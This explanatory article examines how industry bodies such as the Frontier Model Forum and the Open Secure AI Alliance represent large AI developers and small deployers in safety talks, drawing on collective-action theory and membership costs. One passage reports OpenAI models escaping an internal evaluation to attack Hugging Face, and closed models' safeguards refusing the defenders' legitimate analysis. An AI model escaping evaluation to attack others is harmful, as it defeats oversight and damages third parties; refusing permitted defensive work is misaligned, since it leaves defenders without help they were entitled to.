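# How industry bodies represent competing AI developers and smaller deployers in safety talks

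## The companies, their interests and the bodies that speak for them

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are the few companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. A far larger number of companies are downstream deployers, which build on models that other companies trained or run them in their own products or operations. Banks, hospitals and software start-ups can all be deployers.

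All of them have a stake in safety talks, where companies and governments discuss how to test models, who must report failures and who is responsible for harm. Many lack both the staff and the standing to join these talks alone. An industry body, meaning any organisation of companies that acts jointly for its members, can speak for them. To do so, it needs a collective position, which is a single statement or policy that it presents as the view of all its members. Members may compete for the same customers and may range from firms of 20 people to firms with hundreds of thousands of staff, so the collective position is seldom what any one of them would have written.

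### One supply chain

A hypothetical 20-person firm sells clinics software that summarises patient notes. It cannot afford to train its own model. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) puts the cost of training at the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at more than $100 million. The firm instead rents Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic trains and Amazon's cloud company, AWS, hosts on a service called Bedrock. The firm's software sends each patient note to Bedrock and gets a summary back, and the firm may never deal with Anthropic.

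The firm has little say over the terms. To use Fable 5.2, it must choose a setting that lets AWS store its prompts and the model's outputs for up to 30 days and lets AWS staff review them, according to AWS's *Data retention* page. Anthropic makes human review a condition of access, though AWS does not pass the text on to Anthropic. If the firm has promised its clinics that nobody will store their notes, and has set its account to prevent storage, Bedrock rejects its requests to the model.

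The terms can also change quickly. When an earlier model in the series, Fable 5, arrived on Bedrock on 9 June 2026, customers had to agree to share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic. Analysts at Securosis complained in an angry blog post that AWS had given security teams no warning and that customers would now have to amend their data-protection contracts. They also found that AWS and Anthropic gave different accounts of where the data would be stored. AWS has since dropped the sharing. A US Commerce Department export-control directive of 12 June also forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline worldwide (Fortune, 2026). A small firm that built on the model in its first week would have accepted one set of data terms, lost the model within days and later faced different terms, with no say in any of these decisions.

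### What each company knows

Anthropic has information that the firm needs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes what developers know and outsiders generally do not: which data went into training, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal evaluations. Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some of this, including protecting trade secrets and the model's security.

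The EU's AI Act obliges model developers to share some information about their models with the companies that build on them. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) compares what those companies receive with what regulators can obtain. Regulators can get a detailed specification of the model, its training methods and the reasons for the main design choices. Companies further down the chain get only part of that documentation, and only high-level information. Yet if a product counts as high-risk, as recruitment software does and much medical software may, the company that puts it on the market remains legally responsible for showing that it conforms to the Act.

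The Act's remedy is a written agreement between the two companies. It also encourages the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI, to recommend voluntary model terms for such agreements, but the office had not published any when Punzi and colleagues wrote in November 2026. They developed their compliance checklist with the software and compliance teams of a bank. A firm of 20 would face much the same questions with no such teams, and with very little to offer Anthropic in a negotiation. (In the Act's own vocabulary this firm is a "downstream provider" and the clinic is the "deployer"; the broader term "downstream deployer" covers both.)

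The firm learns how the model fails in use. It can see from its logs that summaries drop a dosage when the note is badly formatted, or that doctors keep correcting the same kind of sentence. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) identifies such logs as the primary source of information on how a system behaves in practice. Anthropic is the only company that can retrain the model, but it cannot read the logs on Bedrock and may never hear of the dropped dosages unless the firm reports them.

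Companies do not agree on what counts as an AI incident, which makes reporting harder. Observer's *Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton Call for A.I. Safeguards* (2026) describes this problem among companies that connect AI agents to email, customer records and payment systems. The article gives one business adviser's impression, not survey results, but it suggests that an industry body could set a shared definition, which no single deployer can do alone.

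### Where their interests conflict

Rival developers may agree that models need testing but disagree about the test, because a standard that one company already meets may take a competitor months to reach. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, had just accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), Gomez objected to who writes the guardrails and whom they protect, not to guardrails themselves. Consistent with this, Cohere joined OpenAI and Anthropic in November in signing the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, an international pledge.

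Developers are also divided over access to their models. Some keep their models closed and sell access to them, while others release the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so that anyone can run and modify the model. Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI runs on, launched the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026 to defend open models, and warned that broad restrictions on them would concentrate power in a few closed providers, as Semafor's *Nvidia launches new security initiative for open-source AI* reported.

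Nvidia's best argument came from a recent attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, by OpenAI models that had got out of an internal evaluation. According to Nvidia's account in Engadget's *NVIDIA launches 'Open Secure AI Alliance' initiative to improve cyber defense*, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then used an open model on its own machines to examine more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions.

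The episode shows a real drawback of closed safeguards, though Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models because it sells chips to those who run them. Closed developers have a financial interest too. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, told Tom's Hardware in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that closed developers sincerely hold many of their safety views but that cheaper open models leave them commercially vulnerable. The same article cites an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that open models trail the leading closed American ones by little more than four months. Because a developer can support the same rule out of sincere concern or self-interest, it is hard for a government to tell which is the motive.

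The 20-person firm's most pressing conflict is with its own suppliers, over who bears duties and liability. The terms in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* make customers responsible for both what they put into Bedrock and what comes out. One argument for this is that the firm chose to use the model on patient notes and can watch the results. But it did not choose the training data, cannot inspect it, and cannot repair the model.

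During the negotiation of the AI Act, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which says it represents 45,000 small and medium-sized technology firms, accused large technology companies of trying to keep general-purpose AI out of the law altogether. Exempting general-purpose models would have left the duties with whoever turned them into products. In *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators*, the alliance asked for obligations balanced along the whole supply chain.

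At an event that Axios (2026) held in June, start-up founders also feared that regulators would give large companies access to new frontier models first. They had some reason to worry, since the US government later asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A staged release may be a sensible safety measure, but it can still give the chosen partners a head start. Large deployers can respond by agreeing on common minimum terms for their suppliers, within the limits of competition law, as the adviser in Observer proposes. A firm of 20 people doesn't have that purchasing power unless it joins with others.

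### The kinds of body

Companies can combine in several ways, and the names are not always a guide to what an organisation does.

- A forum brings companies together to discuss problems and publish shared practices, usually without binding them. The Frontier Model Forum does this for large developers, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.
- A trade association collects dues and argues its members' case to governments and the public. The AI Alliance, a network for open AI development, has set up the Open Source AI Association for this purpose.
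- A standards consortium writes shared technical specifications or practices. The Open Secure AI Alliance moved into this work in August 2026, when it proposed its SAFE guidelines; it then had more than 120 members, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).
- A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-funded body that writes rules for its members, checks compliance and can penalise breaches. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to build one, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, on the model of the body that polices US brokerage firms.
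- An information-sharing centre collects reports of threats and flaws from members and passes them on under agreed confidentiality rules. The Frontier Model Forum has taken on a similar role under an information-sharing agreement that it announced in March 2025.
- A confederation has associations as its members, so it represents most companies at one remove. Germany's BDI, a federation of industrial associations, took a position on changes to the AI Act in BDI (2026).

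One organisation can do several of these jobs, and one company can belong to organisations that have different aims. Microsoft, for example, helped to found both the Frontier Model Forum and the Open Secure AI Alliance. A body's description of itself is also not enough to show which side is weaker. The AI Alliance warns that "the other side is well-organized and well-funded", but it lists IBM, Meta, Intel and Oracle among its own members.

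### From the Partnership on AI to the plans of autumn 2026

Amazon, Facebook, Google with its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI on 28 September 2016. DeepMind's *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (Suleyman, 2016) described it as a non-profit forum for open discussion and developing best practices. The founders planned to invite academics, non-profits and policy and ethics specialists onto the board, according to the press release in TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016). eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership* reported that they also pledged not to use the partnership for lobbying, "for the moment at least".

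The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched on 26 July 2023, had a narrower membership and subject. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The dated list in its *Publications* shows that the forum had moved beyond publishing guidance by the time of its information-sharing agreement on 28 March 2025. A few days later, in April 2025, small technology firms gained a registered lobby in Washington, the American Innovators Network.

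In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American organisation to test the most powerful systems before release, and Nvidia launched its alliance for open models. On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to start their Standards Authority by early 2027, without government oversight. The Paris Call followed on 9 November, backed by six governments and ten AI companies. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that Google and Meta did not sign. On 4 December King Charles III hosted the launch of the Dumfries House Principles, a statement on human-centred AI to which Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had contributed.

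The 2016 partnership was meant to have outsiders on its board and, at first, no lobbying role. Ten years later, a smaller core group of three developers was planning a more ambitious body that would set rules for testing and certify auditors.

### What a single position gains and what it costs

Governments have good reasons to prefer one industry position to hundreds. Officials can negotiate with a body that represents a whole industry, and they take a political risk if they ignore it. After its own plan for a public-private regulator stalled, the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government went further, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. The request gave the three companies a strong reason to agree. It also treated their agreement as the industry's,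 although some people in the industry fear that the resulting standards will become a barrier to developers of open models.

To reach one position, a body has to decide who may join, and its members have to compromise, which tends to favour wording they can all accept. The process also takes money for dues and for the staff who read drafts and attend meetings. The Dumfries House Principles grew out of confidential discussions (Ditchley Foundation, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI*, 2026). On liability, they call for developers and deployers to share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms" (The National, *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology*, 2026). Anthropic and the 20-person firm could both endorse that sentence and still disagree about who should pay when a summary leaves out a dosage.

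Excluding small firms is sometimes reasonable. A body that writes tests for frontier models needs members who train such models, and three companies will probably settle a technical question sooner than 120. But its decisions also affect firms further down the supply chain. Rules on incident reporting affect whether a deployer's evidence reaches the developer, and rules on testing affect what the deployer can learn in return. Speed also has drawbacks. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance has complained that rushed work on the detailed rules under the AI Act limited what industry could contribute and favoured large firms.

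Small firms can form their own bodies, but these also need funding. The American Innovators Network promises to represent only start-ups, and its launch partners included Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, two of the best-known start-up investors. The network also sponsored the Axios event at which founders complained of unequal access. An investor with stakes in many start-ups shares some of their interests, but unlike a start-up, it does not have to answer to a customer, such as a clinic, when a product writes a bad summary.

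## Why companies join safety talks or leave them to others

A company that would benefit from safety talks may still do better by staying away and letting others pay for them. The American economist Mancur Olson made the general argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that a small group will often organise to pursue a common interest when each member has a lot to gain, but that a large group whose members each have only a little to gain will not, unless membership also brings them a private benefit. Scholars had often assumed that people or firms with a common interest would organise to pursue it.

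### The case for staying away

*Collective action* (Olson, 2008), a dictionary entry, restates the argument with the example of farmers who want a tariff on imports of their crop. A tariff raises the price for every farmer, including those who never paid dues to the organisation that lobbied for it. One farmer's dues are also very unlikely to decide whether the tariff passes. A self-interested farmer therefore keeps the money and hopes the others pay, which economists call free riding.

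Free riding gets worse as the group grows. If an industry has two identical firms, each receives half of any benefit it wins for the industry, which may be enough to make lobbying worthwhile. Each firm also notices what the other does, so the two can bargain. A firm's share falls to a tenth in a group of ten and a millionth in a group of a million, where nobody notices if one firm does nothing.

Deployers must choose whether to join safety talks or leave them to others. Suppose that 200 deployers would each gain $50,000 if the standard safety tests covered their uses of a model, such as summarising patient notes. Arguing for those tests would cost a firm $60,000 in staff time, so it would lose $10,000 even if it were certain to succeed. No firm would join the talks, and together the 200 firms would forgo $10 million.

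If 200 firms split the $2 million cost of a joint representative, each pays $10,000. Each gains $50,000 if the representative succeeds, which leaves it $40,000 better off. But if the other 199 firms will hire the representative anyway, the last firm gets its $50,000 whether or not it pays, so it saves $10,000 by refusing. Paying makes sense only if the firm's $10,000 raises the chance of success by more than 20 percentage points, because $10,000 is a fifth of $50,000. Its share is only 0.5% of the budget, so if the chance of success rises in proportion to the budget, its payment adds half a percentage point, which is worth $250.

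The firms could agree that nobody pays unless all 200 sign. Each signature would then be decisive, and signing would be worth $40,000. But the threat to call everything off is not very believable, because if five firms refuse, the other 195 would rather hire the representative for about $10,260 each than lose the tests.

If the group also included a large company for which the same tests were worth $5 million, that company would pay the whole $2 million, and the small firms would get the tests for free. Olson calls this the "exploitation of the great by the small" and finds it in military alliances and cartels, where the largest members tend to pay more than their share of the costs.

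Small firms that free ride in safety talks may benefit less than farmers who let others lobby for a tariff. Farmers all want the same tariff, but a large bank and a supplier of clinic software want tests of different things. If the bank pays for the representative, the representative will probably argue for tests of the bank's uses. The clinic supplier saves its dues but gets a standard that somebody else designed.

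Large groups can overcome this problem with what Olson calls selective incentives, rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member has contributed its share. Some trade unions have made membership a condition of employment. American farm organisations have deducted dues from the rebates farmers receive from affiliated cooperatives and insurers. Associations of doctors and lawyers offer their members publications, referrals, insurance and certification. Established groups find such incentives more easily than newcomers do, and Olson concluded that collective action tends to favour those already well placed.

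### Why rival developers cooperate

Frontier developers are few enough to bargain with each other directly, but they are rivals and need a reason to cooperate on safety. One reason is their partly shared reputation. A serious accident with one company's model could make customers and legislators suspicious of all of them. *Meta-Organizations* (Berkowitz, Brunsson and colleagues, 2022) notes that associations sometimes act against a "black sheep" whose behaviour harms the other members' standing. But a shared reputation does not always help safety, because it also gives companies a motive to keep one another's incidents quiet.

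Fear of regulation is another reason companies join safety talks. Industries sometimes regulate themselves to forestall government regulation. The White House's request for agreed standards gave Google, Anthropic and OpenAI this incentive.

The most developed explanation concerns the race between developers. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all working with OpenAI at the time, set it out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Responsible development takes time and money, because a company has to test its systems, study their likely effects and sometimes delay a release. If being first is valuable, a company can get ahead by cutting this work, which gives its rivals a reason to do the same. Once they have all done so, they hold roughly the same places in the race as before, but their systems are more dangerous.

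The analysis treats the problem as a game between two developers. Each can cooperate, by keeping its safety work at an acceptable level, or defect, by letting it fall below that level. The table gives made-up payoffs for one developer.

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Developer cooperates | 10 | 0 |
| Developer defects | 12 | 4 |

Both developers would prefer 10 each to 4 each. Let *p* be the first developer's estimate of the probability that its rival will cooperate. Cooperation then has an expected payoff of 10*p*, and defection has an expected payoff of 12*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 8*p* + 4. Because *p* cannot exceed 1, defection has the higher expected payoff with these numbers, even if the first developer is certain that its rival will cooperate.

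Suppose customers start to avoid companies that cut safety work, and the reward for defecting against a cooperative rival falls from 12 to 8. The developer's choice now depends on how much it trusts the rival. It should cooperate if it thinks the rival is more than two-thirds likely to cooperate (10*p* > 4*p* + 4). Now suppose instead that a regulator fines every defector 5 in the original game. The payoffs for defecting, in the bottom row, become 7 and −1, and cooperation is better whatever the rival does.

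From this structure Askell and colleagues derive five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

- Each company is confident that the others will cooperate.
- The companies expect a large gain if they all cooperate.
- A company that cooperates alone does not lose much.
- A company that exploits the others' cooperation does not gain much.
- The companies expect a bad result if they all defect.

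An industry body can directly affect some of these factors. If members show each other how they test their models, they have more reason to trust each other. If they share safety research, a careful company falls less far behind. The paper suggests opening up in small steps, because a company that has revealed only a little has less to lose if the others don't do the same. A body that only publishes principles does much less to change members' incentives, since they can endorse the principles and still break them.

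AI developers deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier because a company that stops cooperating can expect the others to retaliate later. That threat is weaker if progress is so fast that a single lead could decide the race. Cooperation is also harder in a close race, since a small cut in safety work may be enough to change who is ahead.

The model depends on coming first being at least a moderate advantage, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that it may be no advantage at all, because a later entrant can learn from the leader's mistakes. They also admit that cooperation is a matter of degree and that companies may not be able to tell whether a rival is keeping its word. The difficulty of telling is a serious problem for industry bodies, because a member that has promised only "adequate" testing can cut back a good deal before anyone can show that it has broken the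 promise.

### What later work adds

The 2019 analysis treats deployers mainly as customers. They could reward careful developers by paying more for safer models, but most of them cannot judge how safe a model is, so this pressure is weak. Better-informed deployers would therefore make cooperation between developers easier to sustain. Developers who leave deployers out of safety talks may be losing pressure they need to stay careful.

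Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, expect one or a few producers to supply many companies further down the supply chain, because training a leading model costs a great deal while running it for one more customer costs little. They see a safety argument for such concentration, because a producer under less pressure to release products quickly may take more account of the harm its models could do. But concentration can also raise prices and help producers capture their regulators, and if much of the economy relies on the same model, a single flaw can cause widespread problems.

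When developers cooperate, a deployer benefits if its supplier stops skimping on tests, but loses if the same meetings make suppliers less eager to compete for its business. Whether the deployer should welcome the cooperation depends on what the developers agree about, which is hard to know without attending the meetings.

Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that developers who want to cooperate can be stopped by the fear that competition authorities will treat their agreement as collusion. He considers the Frontier Model Forum useful for general principles, joint policy statements and some exchange of information. Deeper work, such as testing each other's models or binding each other to pause development at an agreed danger level, may need direct agreements between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a pilot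 exercise in 2025.

One item on his list, pooling developers' computing power for safety work, could help smaller companies by letting laboratories with less of it run more tests. He argues for this and the other forms of cooperation by reasoning about their benefits, with little evidence yet of how well they work.

### Pleasing members and being useful to government

Developers that are few and in regular contact could coordinate without a formal body. *The Organization of Business Interests* (Schmitter and Streeck, 1981) quotes Friedrich Engels making a similar point in 1881, that capitalists had no great need of a union because there were so few of them and they met all the time. Yet businesses went on to form many associations. Schmitter and Streeck, who were planning a comparative study of these associations in Western Europe, used a model of two competing pressures to explain what the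 associations do.

An association has to offer its members enough to keep them paying dues, and offer governments enough to gain access and influence. Schmitter and Streeck call these the logic of membership and the logic of influence. These pressures often conflict, because members want an association that defends them and leaves them alone, while officials get most from one that can settle its members' differences and hold them to the result.

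An association can give members a chance to take part and find common ground, put pressure on government for them, sell them services, or control their behaviour. Schmitter and Streeck expected a lasting association to do some of each. An association that only sold services would be a business, and one that only controlled its members would be close to a private government.

An association's control over its members can also solve the free-rider problem. In effect, the association offers the government its members' compliance in exchange for the sole right to supply something, such as a licence or a recognised certificate. A company that needs the certificate then has to deal with the association.

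Companies would have a strong private reason to take part in the planned Standards Authority if governments or large customers came to rely on its certified auditors. For a small firm, this could be worse than the free-rider problem it replaces. The firm can ignore a voluntary association that doesn't represent it, but not easily if it needs the association's approval to sell its product.

The American Innovators Network is closer to the opposite case, a voluntary lobby whose successes would also help start-ups that never joined. Schmitter and Streeck expected associations of this sort to be weak and fragmented, with many non-members. Their paper is a research plan, so these are predictions to test. The paper also notes that large companies can take matters directly to a minister, which is certainly still true. An association has to keep them satisfied or they will bypass it.

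Small firms can still be useful to an association under the logic of influence. The political scientist Gunnar Trumbull argued in *Strength in Numbers* (2012) that broad and scattered interests can gain legitimacy when they mobilise, while officials are often suspicious of concentrated ones. An association of large companies may therefore want small members for credibility. That can get a small firm into the discussions, but its presence there is a poor guide to how much it can change.

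### When the members are organisations

Most theories of organisations assume that the members are people. In *Organizations and meta-organizations*, Ahrne and Brunsson (2005) argued that organisations whose members are other organisations, which they called meta-organisations, work differently and need their own theory. Every industry body with companies as members is a meta-organisation.

Berkowitz, Nils Brunsson and colleagues argue that industry bodies are easy to found because most organisations have far more money than it costs to start or join one. They add that the members are usually much richer than the body, so it depends heavily on them, especially the rich and powerful ones. This describes Microsoft's position well, but not that of a 20-person firm, which might have to take an engineer off its product to read a draft standard.

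Disputes within an industry body are hard to settle. A good argument may persuade a company's representative at a meeting, but the representative may then fail to persuade colleagues. Voting may not help either, because giving each member one vote is not obviously fair when companies differ greatly in size. The body also cannot easily expel a difficult member. A frontier forum that expelled Google, for example, would have a much weaker claim to speak for frontier developers.

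A large member can get its way by threatening to leave, while a small deployer's departure costs the body one subscription. Members also want to keep control of their own decisions, so the body has little authority. Berkowitz and colleagues observe that many such bodies mostly produce standards and other non-binding rules for their members. The Frontier Model Forum's early work on guidance fits that pattern.

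Garaudel (2025), in *Membership in meta-organizations between organizational membership and inter-organizational relationship*, separates three relationships that a member can have with an industry body. The member can be a client that buys services, a constituent that wants representation, or a partner that coordinates its work with other members. Most bodies combine these roles. Free riding is a bigger problem for representation than for services or joint work. A body can refuse services to a firm that hasn't paid, and a firm that stays away from joint work misses at least some of the benefit. Representation is much harder to withhold, and it is what small deployers most need from safety talks.

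### How well the theory fits AI

The clearest private benefits in current AI bodies go to large developers. The Frontier Model Forum's members exchange safety information under an agreement, although, as Felstead notes, few details of the exchange are public. A deployer outside the forum gets only what the forum decides to publish. The forum's members also support an AI Safety Fund, which pays for independent research, but that research benefits everyone, so it gives small firms no reason to join an industry body.

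There is much less public evidence of private benefits for small firms. Start-up founders seem to want early access to new models most, but developers and governments control that. Published guidelines, such as those of the Open Secure AI Alliance, help members and non-members alike. Membership may help a small firm find customers or look respectable, since its name appears beside those of famous companies. This would be a selective incentive, though probably a modest one.

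A body could also write contract terms for its members to use with model suppliers, circulate warnings of model failures, or maintain a checklist for complying with the AI Act. In the example of the 200 deployers, suppose the association gives such a checklist only to firms that pay the $10,000 dues. If the checklist is worth $12,000 to each firm, every firm has a reason to join, and the dues also pay for the representative. But Schmitter and Streeck point out that associations have to compete with private suppliers, which have no representative to pay for. If a consultant sells an equally good checklist for $4,000, the firms will buy that one instead, and the association will lose the money for its representative.

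Olson's theory explains some industry bodies less well. The 45,000 firms that the European DIGITAL SME Alliance says it represents are the sort of group that should fail to organise. Olson did allow for large "federal" groups made up of many small ones, in which members know each other and can put pressure on those who do not contribute. Public subsidies can also sustain an association when its members' dues would not cover its costs.

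Small groups have also been harder to hold together than Olson's theory might suggest. Even the few frontier developers split over whether to sign the Paris Call. Olson's argument assumes that a group's members share an interest, but the interests of open and closed model developers only partly overlap.

Large open-source coalitions are the hardest to explain. The Open Secure AI Alliance attracted its 120-odd members within about a month, though no law required anyone to join. Part of the explanation may be the "exploitation of the great by the small", since Nvidia's commercial stake in open models gives it reason to bear much of the cost itself. That explains why the alliance exists better than why it is so large, because small firms would benefit from a successful defence of open models even if they didn't join.

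Companies may join because membership requires little of them. If firms contribute little more than their names, a long membership list is weak evidence against free riding. Some members may also benefit directly from the work. A company that fixes a flaw in an open security tool can use the fixed tool the same day, and it loses nothing when others copy the fix.

In *The Critical Mass in Collective Action* (1993), the sociologists Gerald Marwell and Pamela Oliver argue that many shared goods cost the same however many people use them, and that a larger group is more likely to include a few members who care enough to pay. Early contributions can also make later ones more worthwhile. Open software fits this account well, because a thousand firms can use a tool that five firms wrote.

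Taking part in safety talks means sending someone to attend each meeting and argue about each draft. The five firms that care enough to go will argue for what they need, and the other firms can't adapt the resulting standard to their own uses as they could adapt open-source code.

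## Admission rules, dues and the cost of taking part

The Frontier Model Forum admits only companies that work with the most capable models and can document their safety work. Other industry bodies accept almost any organisation that applies, but most charge dues, and participating in any of them takes staff time.

### Three tests for joining the Frontier Model Forum

The forum looks at a company's capability, its safety record and its intention to contribute, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page.

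To meet the Frontier Model Forum's capability requirement, a company must give evidence that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or to deploy them at scale. The forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier AI model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months, either on common benchmarks or on tests of high-risk capabilities. In December 2026, for example, a company's model has to beat the models that were already in wide use in December 2025, but not the newest ones. The forum chose this broad definition to include more companies that could contribute.

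A developer that is less than a year behind the leaders should usually pass. If the best open models are about four months behind, as Mozilla estimates, their developers would pass easily. A company that runs frontier models for a very large number of customers without training its own might also qualify under the words "deploy at scale". The 20-person firm that rents a model to summarise patient notes would fail on any reading.

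The safety criterion requires more paperwork. A company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must show that it assesses its models' safety throughout their life and that these assessments can delay or stop a release. It must also show that it supports safety research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of AI's effects on society.

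Large developers now put much of this into a frontier AI framework, a document in which the company sets the capability levels at which it will test a model more closely or add safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum reported in February 2026 that each of its members had published a framework that lists advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

The 20-person firm could not write a meaningful framework for Fable 5.2, because it can withdraw its own product but cannot delay Anthropic's release. The criterion also screens members by opinion, since a developer that considers these risks exaggerated would have to acknowledge them publicly before joining. Members therefore start with more in common than rival companies usually have, which makes a collective position easier to reach but less representative of developers in general. The criterion requires a process that can stop a release, but it sets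 no level of safety that a model must reach.

Finally, a member must commit to taking part in the forum's workshops and activities and to funding its safety work for at least three years. The criteria do not state the fee. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) reports operating revenue of $2 million for the 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025. Members' fees fund the forum. If the six members paid equal shares in 2025, each paid about $500,000, or $1.5 million over the minimum three years at that rate. The real shares may be unequal, but a small firm could not afford anything close to those amounts.

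### Who runs the forum

The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), which the forum's executive director gave to a House subcommittee in June, lists the same six, and the forum has announced no new member since May 2024. Several well-known developers are not members, including Cohere, the French company Mistral and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They may have failed the admission test or never applied.

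The Frontier Model Forum is a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for trade associations and similar business groups. Such groups may lobby, but the forum has a policy against it, and Meserole told the subcommittee that he would not argue for specific policy measures. The forum still advises governments, and its publications list includes comments to US agencies on a draft standard for testing AI systems, in September 2025, and on the security of AI agents, in March 2026.

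An operating board with one representative from each member oversees the Frontier Model Forum. Going by the job titles in the annual report, four of the six representatives work in policy or public affairs. Anthropic's is its head of global affairs, for example, and OpenAI's is its head of national security policy. The board includes no deployers or independent researchers. The forum promised a global advisory board of leaders from across the AI field in an earlier version of *Our mission*, but the current version does not mention one. An advisory board could not have outvoted the members, but it might have given outsiders a regular chance to object before the forum published a document.

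The forum is a small organisation. In the two years, between 55% and 61% of its spending went to programmes and most of the rest to administration. The AI Safety Fund is financed separately, with about $12 million from the four founding members and philanthropic donors such as Schmidt Sciences. The forum took over the fund after the Meridian Institute, which had managed it, announced in June 2025 that it was winding down. The fund has awarded two rounds of grants, worth more than $9 million, to outside research groups, so an organisation can get money through the forum without meeting its membership criteria.

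### Bodies that take almost anyone

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is a standards consortium that works on AI security under OASIS Open, a standards organisation. Any software developer can join its technical work for free, according to CoSAI's *Join Us*. Paying members run the consortium. They approve specifications, choose committee members and decide which documents to submit to international bodies such as ISO. They also get publicity, including their logo on the website and the chance of a quote in a press release.

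CoSAI's dues rise with a firm's number of employees, from $2,600 a year for fewer than 10 to $31,500 for 2,000 or more, while premier members pay $70,000. The rate per employee falls steeply overall, from about $289 at 9 staff to $15.75 at 2,000. But a nine-person firm that hires a tenth person moves up a band, and its dues rise from $2,600 to $6,300. Its rate per employee more than doubles, to $630, compared with $315 for a firm of 20.

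The AI Alliance has a free community and an association that charges dues. It expects each community member to contribute time, talent or assets to at least one working group or project. In early 2026, the association's dues started at $1,250 for companies of up to 99 people and rose to $15,000 for a company of 100 and $50,000 for one of 1,000. "Anchor" members, who join by invitation, paid $75,000.

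By the summer the association had renamed its tiers Platinum, Gold and Silver, with a separate tier for start-ups and small businesses. According to the AI Alliance's *A vibrant, competitive, open AI industry*, the dues pay for a public campaign, briefings for Congress and government agencies, and other policy work, some of which counts as lobbying. Start-up members can join the working groups and attend events, but a seat on the policy steering committee comes with Platinum membership. Start-ups' dues therefore help pay for a campaign that other members direct.

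The Linux Foundation, which hosts many large open-source software projects, runs several relevant bodies. One is the Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after open-source projects for AI agents and had 305 members in October 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Its members must also belong to the Linux Foundation. The smallest companies, those with fewer than 100 staff, pay $5,000 if they already belong and $10,000 if they do not, according to its fee schedule. Platinum membership costs at least $350,000 and is limited to eight companies, with no places available.

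Universities, government bodies and approved non-profits can join the Agentic AI Foundation as associates for free, but a start-up with two founders and no revenue would pay the full $10,000. Large groups can't join cheaply through a small subsidiary, because the foundation counts all the employees of the ultimate parent company. Another Linux Foundation body, the Open Source Security Foundation, charges its general members between $5,000 and $50,000 by headcount, according to FOSS Force.

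The table compares annual dues for companies that do not already belong to the Linux Foundation.

| Employees | CoSAI | AI Alliance association (early 2026) | Agentic AI Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | $2,600 | $1,250 | $10,000 |
| 20 | $6,300 | $1,250 | $10,000 |
| 100 | $12,500 | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| 500 | $19,000 | $15,000 | $35,000 |
| 2,000 | $31,500 | $50,000 | $55,000 |
| 5,000 | $31,500 | $50,000 | $95,000 |
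| Top tier | $70,000 | $75,000 | $370,000 |

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance, formed on 27 July 2026, builds and shares open security tools. Press counts of the founders differ, but Raj names 37 in *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir*. They include large deployers such as Capital One, DoorDash and Siemens, and a few young AI companies such as LangChain and Nous Research. Visa and BlackRock joined within eight days. The alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* invites industry, researchers and government partners to join, and mentions no admission test or fee.

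Amazon, like Microsoft, belongs to both this alliance and the Frontier Model Forum. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had not joined the alliance by early August. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief of the software company Exabeam, said the main frontier developers needed to take part. He also wanted the industry to agree who is liable when an agent goes beyond its task. The best-informed companies may not join even though the invitation is open, and without them the alliance has to study many failures from the outside.

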